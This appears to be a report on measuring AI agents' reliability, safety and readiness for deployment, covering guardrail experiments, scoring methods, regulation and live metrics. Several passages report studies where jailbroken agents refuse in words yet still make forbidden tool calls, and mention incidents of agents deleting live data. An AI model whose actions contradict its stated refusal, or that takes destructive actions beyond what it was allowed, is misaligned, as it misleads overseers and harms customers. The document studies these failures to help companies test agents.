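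Five runs of each of 26 tasks are too few to show that serious violations are rare enough. Even if an agent had none in 130 runs, its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, or 23 in every 1,000 refunds. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat the same tasks and the judge makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, so their results provide little evidence about how the agent handles customers who try to manipulate it.

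Wrong refund amounts are fairly easy to prevent, because ordinary code can compare each refund with the order. But it can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund for a kettle she may have dropped.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because serious violations are rare, so an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of consistency, robustness and predictability, and causes a disaster in 1% of runs. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety as a fourth equal part would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead. This seems right, but their safety score is also an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem. A limit on the number of serious violations would be stricter.

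### Whether refusing in words means refusing to act

A company can't establish that an agent is safe just by chatting with it, because an agent can refuse a harmful request in words and still act on it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for this in February on six models in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. The agents had imitation tools that returned invented data, and they received requests for things the rules forbid, such as confidential patient records. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, such as asking it to play a character who ignores the rules.

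Cartagena and Teixeira counted a run as a gap if the agent attempted a forbidden tool call but, in its final message, refused the request and revealed no personal data. They ran each request with three sets of instructions: one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. Even with the safety instructions, 219 of about 4,500 runs (5%) were gaps. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 when it was encouraged to use tools: it attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

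An agent with a low gap rate can still be unsafe. With neutral instructions, only 7% of GLM-4.7's runs were gaps, but it attempted a forbidden call in 77%, usually without refusing. The policy-violation rate is therefore more important, although it can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the lowest rate with neutral instructions, at 20%, but it used no tools in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models attempted something forbidden 76% to 89% of the time.

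Some gaps are also less serious than they sound. If an agent looks up a patient's record but declines to pass it on, the person asking learns nothing. But with a refund or a deletion, the harm happens as soon as the tool call runs.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a guardrail that blocked forbidden calls. With neutral instructions, it reduced how often personal data appeared in the replies of all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. It did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a change of less than about ten points.

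Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured something different. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a version for an agent with tools, and a version that put the agent under pressure. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each harmful request that a model refused in chat, they checked whether it made an unsafe call in the matching run with tools. The highest figure was 66%, for Qwen3-14B under pressure. Without added pressure, the results were:

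| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column follows from the paper's other figures. It would equal the column before it if refusals in chat were unrelated to the agent's actions, but all five models made fewer unsafe calls on the requests they had refused. A refusal is therefore some evidence of what the agent will do, though very weak evidence for Qwen3-14B. Comparing models by their refusals works no better, since Qwen3-14B and Llama refused almost equally often in chat.

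Command R's figures are low largely because it made few tool calls. It used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in behaviour could come partly from the wording, because the chat prompts did not mention tools while the other versions named specific ones. They also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

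Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, also found that refusing in text was loosely connected to withholding tool calls. They tested seven small open-weight models that could fetch web pages. About a third of the calls the models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. Training the models to refuse in text reduced these calls in some cases, so the two behaviours are not independent.

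A company that looks only at tool calls will also miss harmful answers. In their results, Mistral 7B fetched a page for 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly without using the tool.

### Why one experiment found almost no gap

Verma and colleagues got a very different result when they tested RAIL Guard, their company's guardrail, on tool calls. They gave four models 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, databases and system administration. In 1,600 runs without a guardrail, they found one case where an agent refused in its text but still acted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to loosen the permissions on a sensitive system file, but in the same run it made a call that changed them to a slightly stricter but still unsafe setting.

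This does not contradict Gupta and colleagues, because they compared separate runs. An agent that refuses in chat but acts without objection when it has tools counts as a failure in Gupta's study but not in Verma's.

The disagreement with Cartagena and Teixeira is harder to explain, since both teams looked for a refusal and a forbidden call in the same run. Verma and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better at matching their actions to their words. This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams tested GPT-5.2. Cartagena and Teixeira found that, with neutral instructions, the model refused in about 30% of the runs in which it attempted a forbidden call. At that rate, about six of its 20 unsafe runs in the RAIL Guard experiment would have included a refusal, but none did.

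Differences in the scenarios are a more likely reason. Cartagena and Teixeira mostly used jailbreaks, and in four of their six fields they counted any call to a tool that held sensitive data as forbidden. Verma and colleagues say their scenarios drew a clear line between safe and unsafe actions.

The definitions may matter just as much. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the final message, after the agent had seen the results of its calls, so they counted agents that looked at a record and then declined to share it. Verma and colleagues required the refusal and the call to be simultaneous, which probably excludes such cases. Scoring one set of trajectories under both definitions could settle this.

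Verma's agents took unsafe actions and almost never refused first, so a company that monitored them by searching for refusals would have learned very little about what they did.

### Checking the reply or checking the call

Verma and colleagues compared four setups. One had no guardrail. Another checked the agent's text and stopped its tool calls if the text failed. A third checked each proposed call, including its arguments and the user's request, before it ran. The last did the same but told the agent why a call had failed and let it make a new plan. This table shows the share of runs with an unsafe action:

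| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Tool call, with replanning | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The paper gives 1,600 runs for each setup, but these percentages match whole numbers of runs only if each model had 250 runs, or 1,000 in total. This is probably because 250 of the 400 scenarios involved something unsafe and the other 150 were legitimate tasks.

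On that count, runs with unsafe actions fell from 106 with no check to 71 with replanning, a drop of a third that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Checking text left 81 unsafe runs and checking calls left 77, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.744). Chance could also easily explain the further drop from 77 to 71 with replanning (p = 0.614). The experiment therefore supports using some kind of guardrail, but it is weak evidence that checking calls works better than checking text.

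The models may differ in ways the average doesn't show. The text check worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Verma and colleagues explain by saying that the model tends not to make a call when it refuses in words. For the other three models combined, checking calls left 60 unsafe runs and checking text left 75. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is large enough that a company should try both checks on its own agent.

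A better text score does not guarantee safer actions. GPT-5.3's answers failed the company's text evaluation less often than GPT-5.2's (9.4% against 17.0%), but the model took unsafe actions about twice as often. Verma and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's focus on coding agents made GPT-5.3 more likely to use tools in general.

The paper also reports that the checks did not stop agents from doing legitimate work, but its figures conflict. Task completion in the four setups is 70% to 71% in the text but 34% to 38% in a chart. Completion barely changes between setups in either set of figures, so the checks may well have had little effect on it. But a company can't tell from the paper whether these agents completed most of their legitimate tasks or only about a third. The false positive rate was around 2%, so if unsafe calls were very rare, most blocks would be wrong.

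When the guardrail sent agents back to replan, none of the 31 attempts led to a different unsafe call. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Without a check, agents took unsafe actions in 21.5% of system administration runs and the same share of runs involving files and databases. Replanning reduced these rates to 16.5% and 10.5%, respectively. The Replit and PocketOS deletions were failures of this kind. A company can prevent many such failures without having a model judge each call, by giving the agent an access token that can't delete live data and keeping backups where the token can't reach them.

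## Turning the measurements into a decision to deploy

After measuring an agent's success rate, consistency, cost and rule-breaking, a company still has to decide whether to release it, and different agents may do best on different measures. Researchers have proposed averaging the results into one score, setting a minimum standard for each measure, and finding the cheapest amount of human review that makes the agent reliable enough.

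### Averaging everything into one score

Mehta, whose cost figures for six agents appeared earlier, combines five measurements into a score called CLEAR, for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability:

$$\text{CLEAR} = w_C C + w_L L + w_E E + w_A A + w_R R$$

C and L are cost and response time, rescaled so that the best of the agents compared gets 1 and the worst gets 0. E is the success rate and R is pass^8. A is policy adherence, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of violations to actions to which a rule applied. The weights add up to 1 and default to 0.2 each.

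Mehta doesn't report the agents' overall scores, but they follow from the paper's other figures:

| Agent | Cost | Speed | Success rate | Policy adherence | pass^8 | CLEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain-Tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Plan-Execute | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| ToolFormer | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
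| ReAct-GPT4 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Reflexion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

A score like this works best when one agent is better at almost everything. Domain-Tuned leads on every measure except success rate, and it stays in first place until success rate gets about 91% of the weight and the other measures split the rest equally. A team with dozens of versions of an agent could reasonably use CLEAR to pick a few for closer testing.

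With this formula, an agent can make up for breaking rules by being cheap and fast. ToolFormer broke a rule in 18% of the actions where one applied, twice as often as Reflexion, but scored far higher. If ReAct-GPT-o3 had broken a rule every time one applied, its score would have fallen only to 0.631, still just above ReAct-GPT4's 0.629. Mehta calls policy violations "hard failures" and says one unauthorised disclosure can invalidate otherwise perfect work, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

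Changing the weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For financial services, Mehta suggests weights of 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance. If the other three measures share the remaining 0.3 equally, ToolFormer still scores higher than Reflexion, 0.68 to 0.59.

An agent's rank can also depend on which other agents are in the comparison. If Mehta had included a seventh agent that cost $20 and took a minute per task, the original six would have scored closer together on cost and speed, and Plan-Execute would have overtaken ReAct-GPT-o3.

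### Whether CLEAR predicts success in production

Mehta reports a correlation of 0.83 between CLEAR and people's ratings of how ready an agent was to deploy, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The ratings came from fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies, each of whom looked at results on 40 tasks and rated the agent on a five-point scale. Mehta describes the correlation as predicting production success, but the study didn't measure success in production.

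The study is therefore some evidence that experienced people care about more than accuracy when they judge an agent. They said they valued reliability most, then policy compliance and cost. Their judgements could still be wrong. Mehta doesn't say whether they saw each agent's cost, speed and reliability figures. If they did, the high correlation may only mean that they weighed the same numbers the formula uses.

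The sample size behind the correlation of 0.41 is also unclear. The paper gives a p-value of 0.03, which implies about 28 data points. That doesn't match the 15 experts, the 40 tasks each expert rated, the six agents or the 600 ratings. A better test would record each agent's score before release and compare it with measured results some months later.

### Setting a minimum for every measure

Ali and colleagues set separate thresholds for each measure, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The outer threshold is the worst result the company could accept with its current safeguards. The inner threshold is stricter, and a system that meets it could be expanded without adding safeguards. The managers responsible for the business process, the model and risk agree on both thresholds before they see any results.

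The company rejects a system that misses any outer threshold. If a system meets all the outer thresholds but misses an inner one, the company can release it on conditions, such as extra review or a narrower range of cases, and sets a date for reaching the inner threshold. The company can expand the use of a system that meets every inner threshold.

A system meets a threshold only if the worse end of its 95% confidence interval does. In the credit-memo pilot, the outer and inner thresholds for the hallucination rate were 10% and 5%. If the better model's 1.6% rate came from 125 sentences, the interval would extend to 5.7%, above the inner threshold, and the system would get only conditional approval on this measure. With 1,250 sentences, the interval would extend only to 2.5%, and the system would pass.

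This rule rarely approves a system with a serious weakness, which is the best argument for it. If a system's true result on one measure is no better than the threshold, it has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that measure by luck, and adding more measures can only lower its chance of approval. This protection weakens if the company tries many configurations. If 20 configurations have true results exactly at the threshold on one measure, the chance that at least one passes that measure is about 40%. The company should therefore test the configuration it selects again on new cases.

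Requiring a system to pass every threshold also rejects good systems. The pilot had six measures with thresholds. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each one and the results are independent, it passes all six only 53% of the time. With 20 measures, it would pass them all 12% of the time. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend setting thresholds only for measures linked to a material harm.

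Larger samples also help. Ali and colleagues recommend choosing a sample large enough that the margin of error is no wider than the gap between the two thresholds:

$$n \geq \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here p is the expected result and δ is the gap. For an expected 85% and a gap of five points, n is 196. But this sample is too small if the inner threshold is 80% and the true result is 85%, because the system would pass only about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take around 400 graded items.

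The bank's results show how much sample size matters. With Gemini 2.5, the step that checked drafts against policy caught 80% of breaches and omissions, and the thresholds were 75% and 80%. Ali and colleagues give Gemini conditional approval because its score does not exceed the upper threshold, but they point out that this distinction is meaningless without an interval. If the 80% came from 100 breaches and omissions, the interval would run from 71% to 87%, and its lower end would fall below even the 75% threshold. Ali and colleagues' algorithm would then return a rejection and flag the sample as too small, in which case they advise grading more items before reaching a verdict.

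They also use autonomy and possible harm to decide how much testing a system needs. Autonomy runs from 0 to 4 and harm from 1 to 4, and the level of testing is the average of the two, rounded up. The refund agent acts on live systems, and people check its work only afterwards, so its autonomy is 4. It also changes records, which puts its harm at 3 or more. Its testing level is therefore 4, the highest, which adds deliberate attacks, independent validation and monitoring in live use. This much testing is reasonable even for an $80 refund because an agent with access to the shop's payments could make the same mistake thousands of times.

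### How the ranking changes with the weights

Thresholds don't say which of two acceptable systems is better, so Ali and colleagues add a weighted score for ranking. It gives each measure 0 points at the outer threshold, 1 at the inner threshold and at most 3. These points follow from the pilot's results, after swapping the two irrelevance thresholds, which the bank had recorded the wrong way round:

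| Measure | Outer | Inner | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation precision | 65% | 70% | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Key-element capture | 50% | 55% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Irrelevance rate | 55% | 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 5% | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| Precision of the policy check | 75% | 80% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Recall of the policy check | 75% | 80% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Average | | | 2.45 | 2.59 |

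With equal weights, Llama wins because its policy check missed less. Ali and colleagues report that Gemini wins by 2.62 to 2.37 when hallucinations get a weight of 0.30, citations 0.25 and each remaining measure 0.15. But these weights add up to 1.15, and using them as printed puts Llama ahead by 2.76 to 2.75. If the other four measures share the remaining 0.45 instead, Gemini wins by 2.38 to 2.31, so the ranking does change, but the margin is smaller than the paper reports.

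The three-point cap matters just as much. Without it, Gemini would win 4.68 to 4.29 even with equal weights. Ali and colleagues recommend fixing the weights and the cap before seeing results, and showing how the ranking changes under other weights. Fixing them in advance stops managers from choosing weights that favour their preferred model. When the scores are this close, though, the company should choose on cost or collect more data.

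Ali and colleagues conjecture that a company would reverse fewer approvals if it used separate thresholds instead of any weighted average, but they have not tested this.

### Finding the cheapest review that is reliable enough

Both methods so far produce a verdict on a fixed configuration. *READY or Not*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the data company Scale AI, instead addresses how much human review an agent needs. Its method, READY, searches for the cheapest oversight policy that reaches a reliability target.

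Suppose an agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The company accepts the cases above some level of confidence and sends the rest to reviewers. Let c be the share of cases it accepts without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Out of N cases, the company accepts cN, of which caN are correct. It reviews the other (1 − c)N, of which (1 − c)hN end up correct. Adding the correct cases and dividing by N gives the reliability of the agent and reviewers together:

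$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

Two agents that are equally accurate can have very different values of R. Suppose both are right on 72% of cases, the company accepts 70% of each agent's cases, and 95% of reviewed cases end up correct:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without review | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 80% | 74% |
| Errors sent to reviewers, per 100 cases | 14.0 of 28 | 9.8 of 28 |
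| Reliability with review | 84.5% | 80.3% |

Agent A's confidence predicts its mistakes better than Agent B's does, so reviewers see half of A's mistakes and about a third of B's. If the company picked cases for review at random, reliability would be 78.9% for both agents.

Rearranging the formula gives the share of cases that need review to reach a given reliability:

$$1 - c = \frac{R - a}{h - a}$$

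If B's accuracy on accepted cases stayed at 74%, the company would have to review half of B's cases to match A's 84.5%. At the refund shop, where a check costs 50 cents, review would cost 25 cents per request instead of 15. The real difference would probably be smaller, since accepting only the cases B is most confident about usually raises accuracy on them.

Under the formula, review also can't raise R above h if the agent's accepted cases are less accurate than the reviewed ones, no matter how many cases people check.

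### READY's test on clinical audits

The researchers tested READY on 16 agents and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose each agent's confidence threshold, then tested that fixed threshold on the other half. An agent qualified if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for R reached the target.

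GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 was also more accurate on the cases it handled without review, at about 84% compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well an agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (a correlation of −0.12), so a company can't infer one from the other.

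GLM-5.2's result shows why the second half of the cases matters. It was one of the three most accurate agents, and its estimated reliability was 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed. But the lower end of its interval was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and none gave a suitable threshold, so it qualified only when people reviewed every case.

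The researchers aimed five points above the target on the first half to allow for luck in choosing the threshold. With this margin, 95% of the chosen policies qualified across a range of targets, compared with 46% without it. A company that uses the same cases to pick a threshold and report its reliability will therefore often overstate that reliability.

The biggest weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. When they repeated the analysis with other values, the share of cases needing review changed a lot:

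| Assumed accuracy after review | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap between the agents is 27 points if reviewers are mediocre and less than two if they are perfect. Sonnet 5 needs no more review than GPT-5.4 in any row, so the finding that it needs less is more reliable than the size of the gap.

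Using the same h for both agents also favours the one that sends more of its errors to reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of each agent's errors and never spoil a correct answer. Then h is 86% for A and 90% for B, because a larger share of A's reviewed cases contain errors. With these values, A's reliability is 81.8% and B's is 78.9%, so A's lead shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.9. A company should measure h separately for each agent, using the same planted errors it uses to measure the reviewer catch rate.

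A target of 76% is also low, since it allows almost one case in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, people would have to review over 90% of each agent's cases. This result is weak evidence about the agents, because 85% plus the five-point margin is 90%, exactly the accuracy that the researchers assumed for reviewed cases. Reaching 90% therefore required reviewing almost every case.

The definition of success also affects how much review is needed. When agents also had to follow the proper process to succeed, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%. Sending people all "indeterminate" answers, along with low-confidence "yes" and "no" answers, required slightly less review on average (49%), although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A company should therefore compare confidence with simple rules based on the type of case.

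READY, as tested, assumes that review happens before an answer takes effect, so the refund agent would have to propose each payment and wait for approval in doubtful cases.

Separate thresholds are best for rules that the shop can't allow the agent to break often, such as checking a customer's identity. Among the agents that meet the thresholds, the shop can choose the one with the lowest total cost of running it, reviewing its work and paying for its remaining errors. A weighted score adds little at that point, because the shop has already put these costs in dollars.

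### How many tests a rare harm needs

READY allows a company to set a separate limit on rare, serious harm, but showing that an agent meets it takes many tests.

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person with probability p on each request. The chance of seeing no wrong payments in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

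The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 clean tests, or more if any test ends in a wrong payment:

| Wrong payments seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
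| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

The shop should choose the number of tests in advance. If it plans 3,000 tests but would run another 1,700 tests after seeing one wrong payment, the chance of approving an agent whose true rate of wrong payments is one in 1,000 rises from 5% to almost 8%.

An agent also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate of wrong payments is one in 10,000, it has a 74% chance of making none in 3,000 tests. At one in 3,000, which is still within the limit, the chance is 37%.

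The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble the requests the agent will receive. Running 30 requests 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but if the agent always handles a given request the same way, those results contain no more information than 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%. *READY or Not* therefore groups repeated runs of the same case when it calculates confidence intervals. The rule also does not cover customers who deliberately look for weaknesses, because their requests are not a random sample.

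A guardrail can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the agent attempts no wrong payments in 300 tests, the upper bound on its rate of attempts is 1%. If the guardrail then blocks all 30 wrong payments the shop feeds it, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the rate of wrong payments that get through, after 330 tests, although the confidence in this combined bound is at least 90% rather than 95%. The main risk is that the 30 test payments may be easier to spot than the agent's actual mistakes.

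### What bank supervisors and the EU require

US bank supervisors don't currently set a pass mark for agents. In April 2026, the three main federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. The part of Ali and colleagues' paper that maps their evidence to the 2011 guidance is therefore out of date.

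Banks still need controls on agents despite the exclusion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion as leaving agents under the general expectations for risk management. The new guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, examiners will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or unsafe practices, that result from managing model risk badly.

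Banks can still apply its principles to agents voluntarily. It recommends validating a model before first use, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and monitoring it afterwards, including when the model comes from a vendor. Mehta's expert study did not compare output with real outcomes.

Supervisors have since published material that covers AI more directly. A framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners evaluate how banks use "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, in areas such as customer service and lending. It covers testing, human controls, performance monitoring, documentation and independent challenge, and it sorts uses into tiers by risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A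 bank that can't show how it tested an agent may therefore have trouble in an examination, even though the federal guidance on model risk doesn't apply.

The EU's AI Act imposes legally binding duties on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and logging for systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. These duties would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to the refund agent. The credit category concerns individuals, so it is also unlikely to include the bank's memos on corporate borrowers.

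Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act covers companies that use AI systems as well as those that make them. A company that buys an agent from a vendor therefore still has responsibilities under the Act.

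Ali and colleagues match their evidence to these duties, using the agreed thresholds for risk management, the grading records for accuracy, and the approval decision for human oversight. This is their interpretation, not a regulator's. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no percentage, so a company would still have to explain why it chose a threshold of, say, 5% for unsupported sentences.

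## Measuring an agent in live use

Companies often don't know the right answer in live use, so they judge an agent by indirect signs of success. A shop's logs, for example, record whether a conversation ended without an employee stepping in, but not whether the customer got what she needed.

### What companies count

| Measure | What it counts | Who counts it, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution rate | Share of requests the agent solves | The company or the vendor, at the end of the conversation or after a waiting period |
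| Containment | Share of conversations that never reach an employee | Software, when the conversation ends |
| Escalation rate | Share of conversations the agent passes to an employee | Software, at the handover |
| Repeat contacts | Share of customers who come back about the same problem | Software, after a waiting period such as a week |
| Reopened cases | Share of closed cases that someone opens again | The ticket system, when it happens |
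| User ratings | Answers to a survey | Customers who choose to answer, usually straight afterwards |
| Complaints | Objections that customers send to the company | Staff, often days or weeks later |
| Sampled expert review | Share of a random sample that experts judge correct | Experts, after the conversation |

Resolution matters most to the shop, but it is hard to count because someone has to decide whether the agent solved the problem. Containment is often used instead because it is easy to count.

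Passing a case to an employee can be the correct outcome, so a high escalation rate isn't necessarily bad. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, therefore treats escalation as a secondary measure. Its main live measure is satisfaction.

### How containment can rise while service gets worse

Suppose the shop changes its agent so that it keeps trying for longer before it offers an employee. Each version receives 1,000 requests, and employees solve every case they take:

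| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent solves the request | 600 | 620 |
| An employee takes over and solves it | 300 | 130 |
| The customer gives up | 100 | 250 |
| Containment | 70% | 87% |
| All requests solved | 900 | 750 |

Containment rises by 17 points because customers who give up never reach an employee. The agent solves 20 more requests, but 150 fewer customers get help.

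A stricter definition only partly fixes this. Suppose the shop counts a request as resolved if no employee takes part and the customer doesn't come back within seven days. If 60% of the customers who give up come back, the other 40% still count as resolved. The measured resolution rate rises from 64% to 72%, although the true rate rises only from 60% to 62%.

The change also lowers staff costs. Employees take over 170 fewer requests, which saves $510 at $3.00 each, but 90 more customers come back, which costs $270 if employees handle them. That leaves a saving of $240. Another 60 customers give up for good, so the change saves money overall only if losing each of them costs the shop less than $4.00.

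An expert who read a sample of 100 contained conversations from each version would find about 86 solved requests before the change and 71 after it.

The definition matters even more if a vendor charges per resolution. At $1 per resolution, the shop would pay $870 for the new version's 1,000 requests if every contained conversation counts, $720 under the seven-day rule and $620 if only solved requests count. The contract should specify who decides whether a request is resolved and allow the shop to check a sample.

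### Five support agents at Nubank

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has published live results for five support agents in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, a paper by its own staff (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026).

The bank reports a self-service rate, the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without an employee. It also measures a transactional Net Promoter Score (tNPS) by asking customers right after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. Such scores are usually the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. A gain of 37 points could therefore come from 18.5% of customers moving from the bottom group to the top one, so it doesn't mean that 37% more customers were happy.

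The first two columns of results show each agent's gain over the system it was tested against, in percentage points:

| Agent | Self-service rate | tNPS | Agent's tNPS minus human experts' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Product explanations | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

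Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise tNPS by sending difficult cases or frustrated customers to employees, which lowers the self-service rate. tNPS and the self-service rate both rose for four of the five agents, so this can't be the main reason for their gains. The debt agent's return rate also improved, which is some evidence that its customers weren't just giving up.

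Much of the gain in the card-delivery result may come from letting the agent act on customers' requests. The baseline agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to an employee, while later versions could track a card and order a replacement. The results table also gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

The comparison with human experts probably makes the agents look better relative to employees than they are, because Nubank scores the two separately and employees receive the cases that the agents couldn't handle. A company comparing two versions of an agent can avoid this problem by averaging the ratings of everyone who started with each version, even if an employee finished the conversation.

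### A/B tests

An A/B test is more reliable than a before-and-after comparison, where a rush of refunds after Christmas could make the agent look worse. The shop should randomly assign customers rather than conversations, so that a returning customer gets the same version and the repeat contact counts against it. The shop can also limit the damage from a bad version by giving it only a small share of traffic at first, as Nubank does by starting new versions at 1% to 5%.

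Small improvements take a lot of traffic to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ in a rate near p, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The shop needs about 9,600 requests per version to detect a rise in the resolution rate from 60% to 62%, and about 380 per version to detect a rise of ten points.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two versions are equally good. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports in unusual detail on A/B tests of Copilot's inline suggestions, which are simpler than an agent because they only propose code as a programmer types. In one test, a new combination of models changed the number of accepted suggestions by −2.6%, with a margin of 9.4 points either way, so the true effect could have been a 12% drop.

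Testing many measures makes a false positive more likely. The Copilot team reported 12 measures per test. If these were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would still look significant 46% of the time. The final version reduced dismissed suggestions by 10%, but this was no longer significant after the team corrected for the number of measures.

An A/B test can also miss faults that none of its measures cover. Two earlier candidates passed the offline tests and showed no problems in the A/B results, but people who tried them found that the candidates made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines.

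The tests also show that the software around a model matters. Dismissals fell by 22% when the team changed only the editor software, to stop it from showing a suggestion again in another form after the user had ignored it.

### Who answers the survey

Voluntary ratings are biased if satisfied and dissatisfied customers respond at different rates. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied, but 5% of them answer the survey, compared with 20% of the dissatisfied customers. Out of 1,000 customers, 40 from each group answer, so measured satisfaction is 50%.

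A change in the agent can also change the bias. If the survey appears only at the end of a conversation, customers who give up halfway never see it. In the containment example, this would remove 250 unhappy customers from the new version's ratings but only 100 from the old one's.

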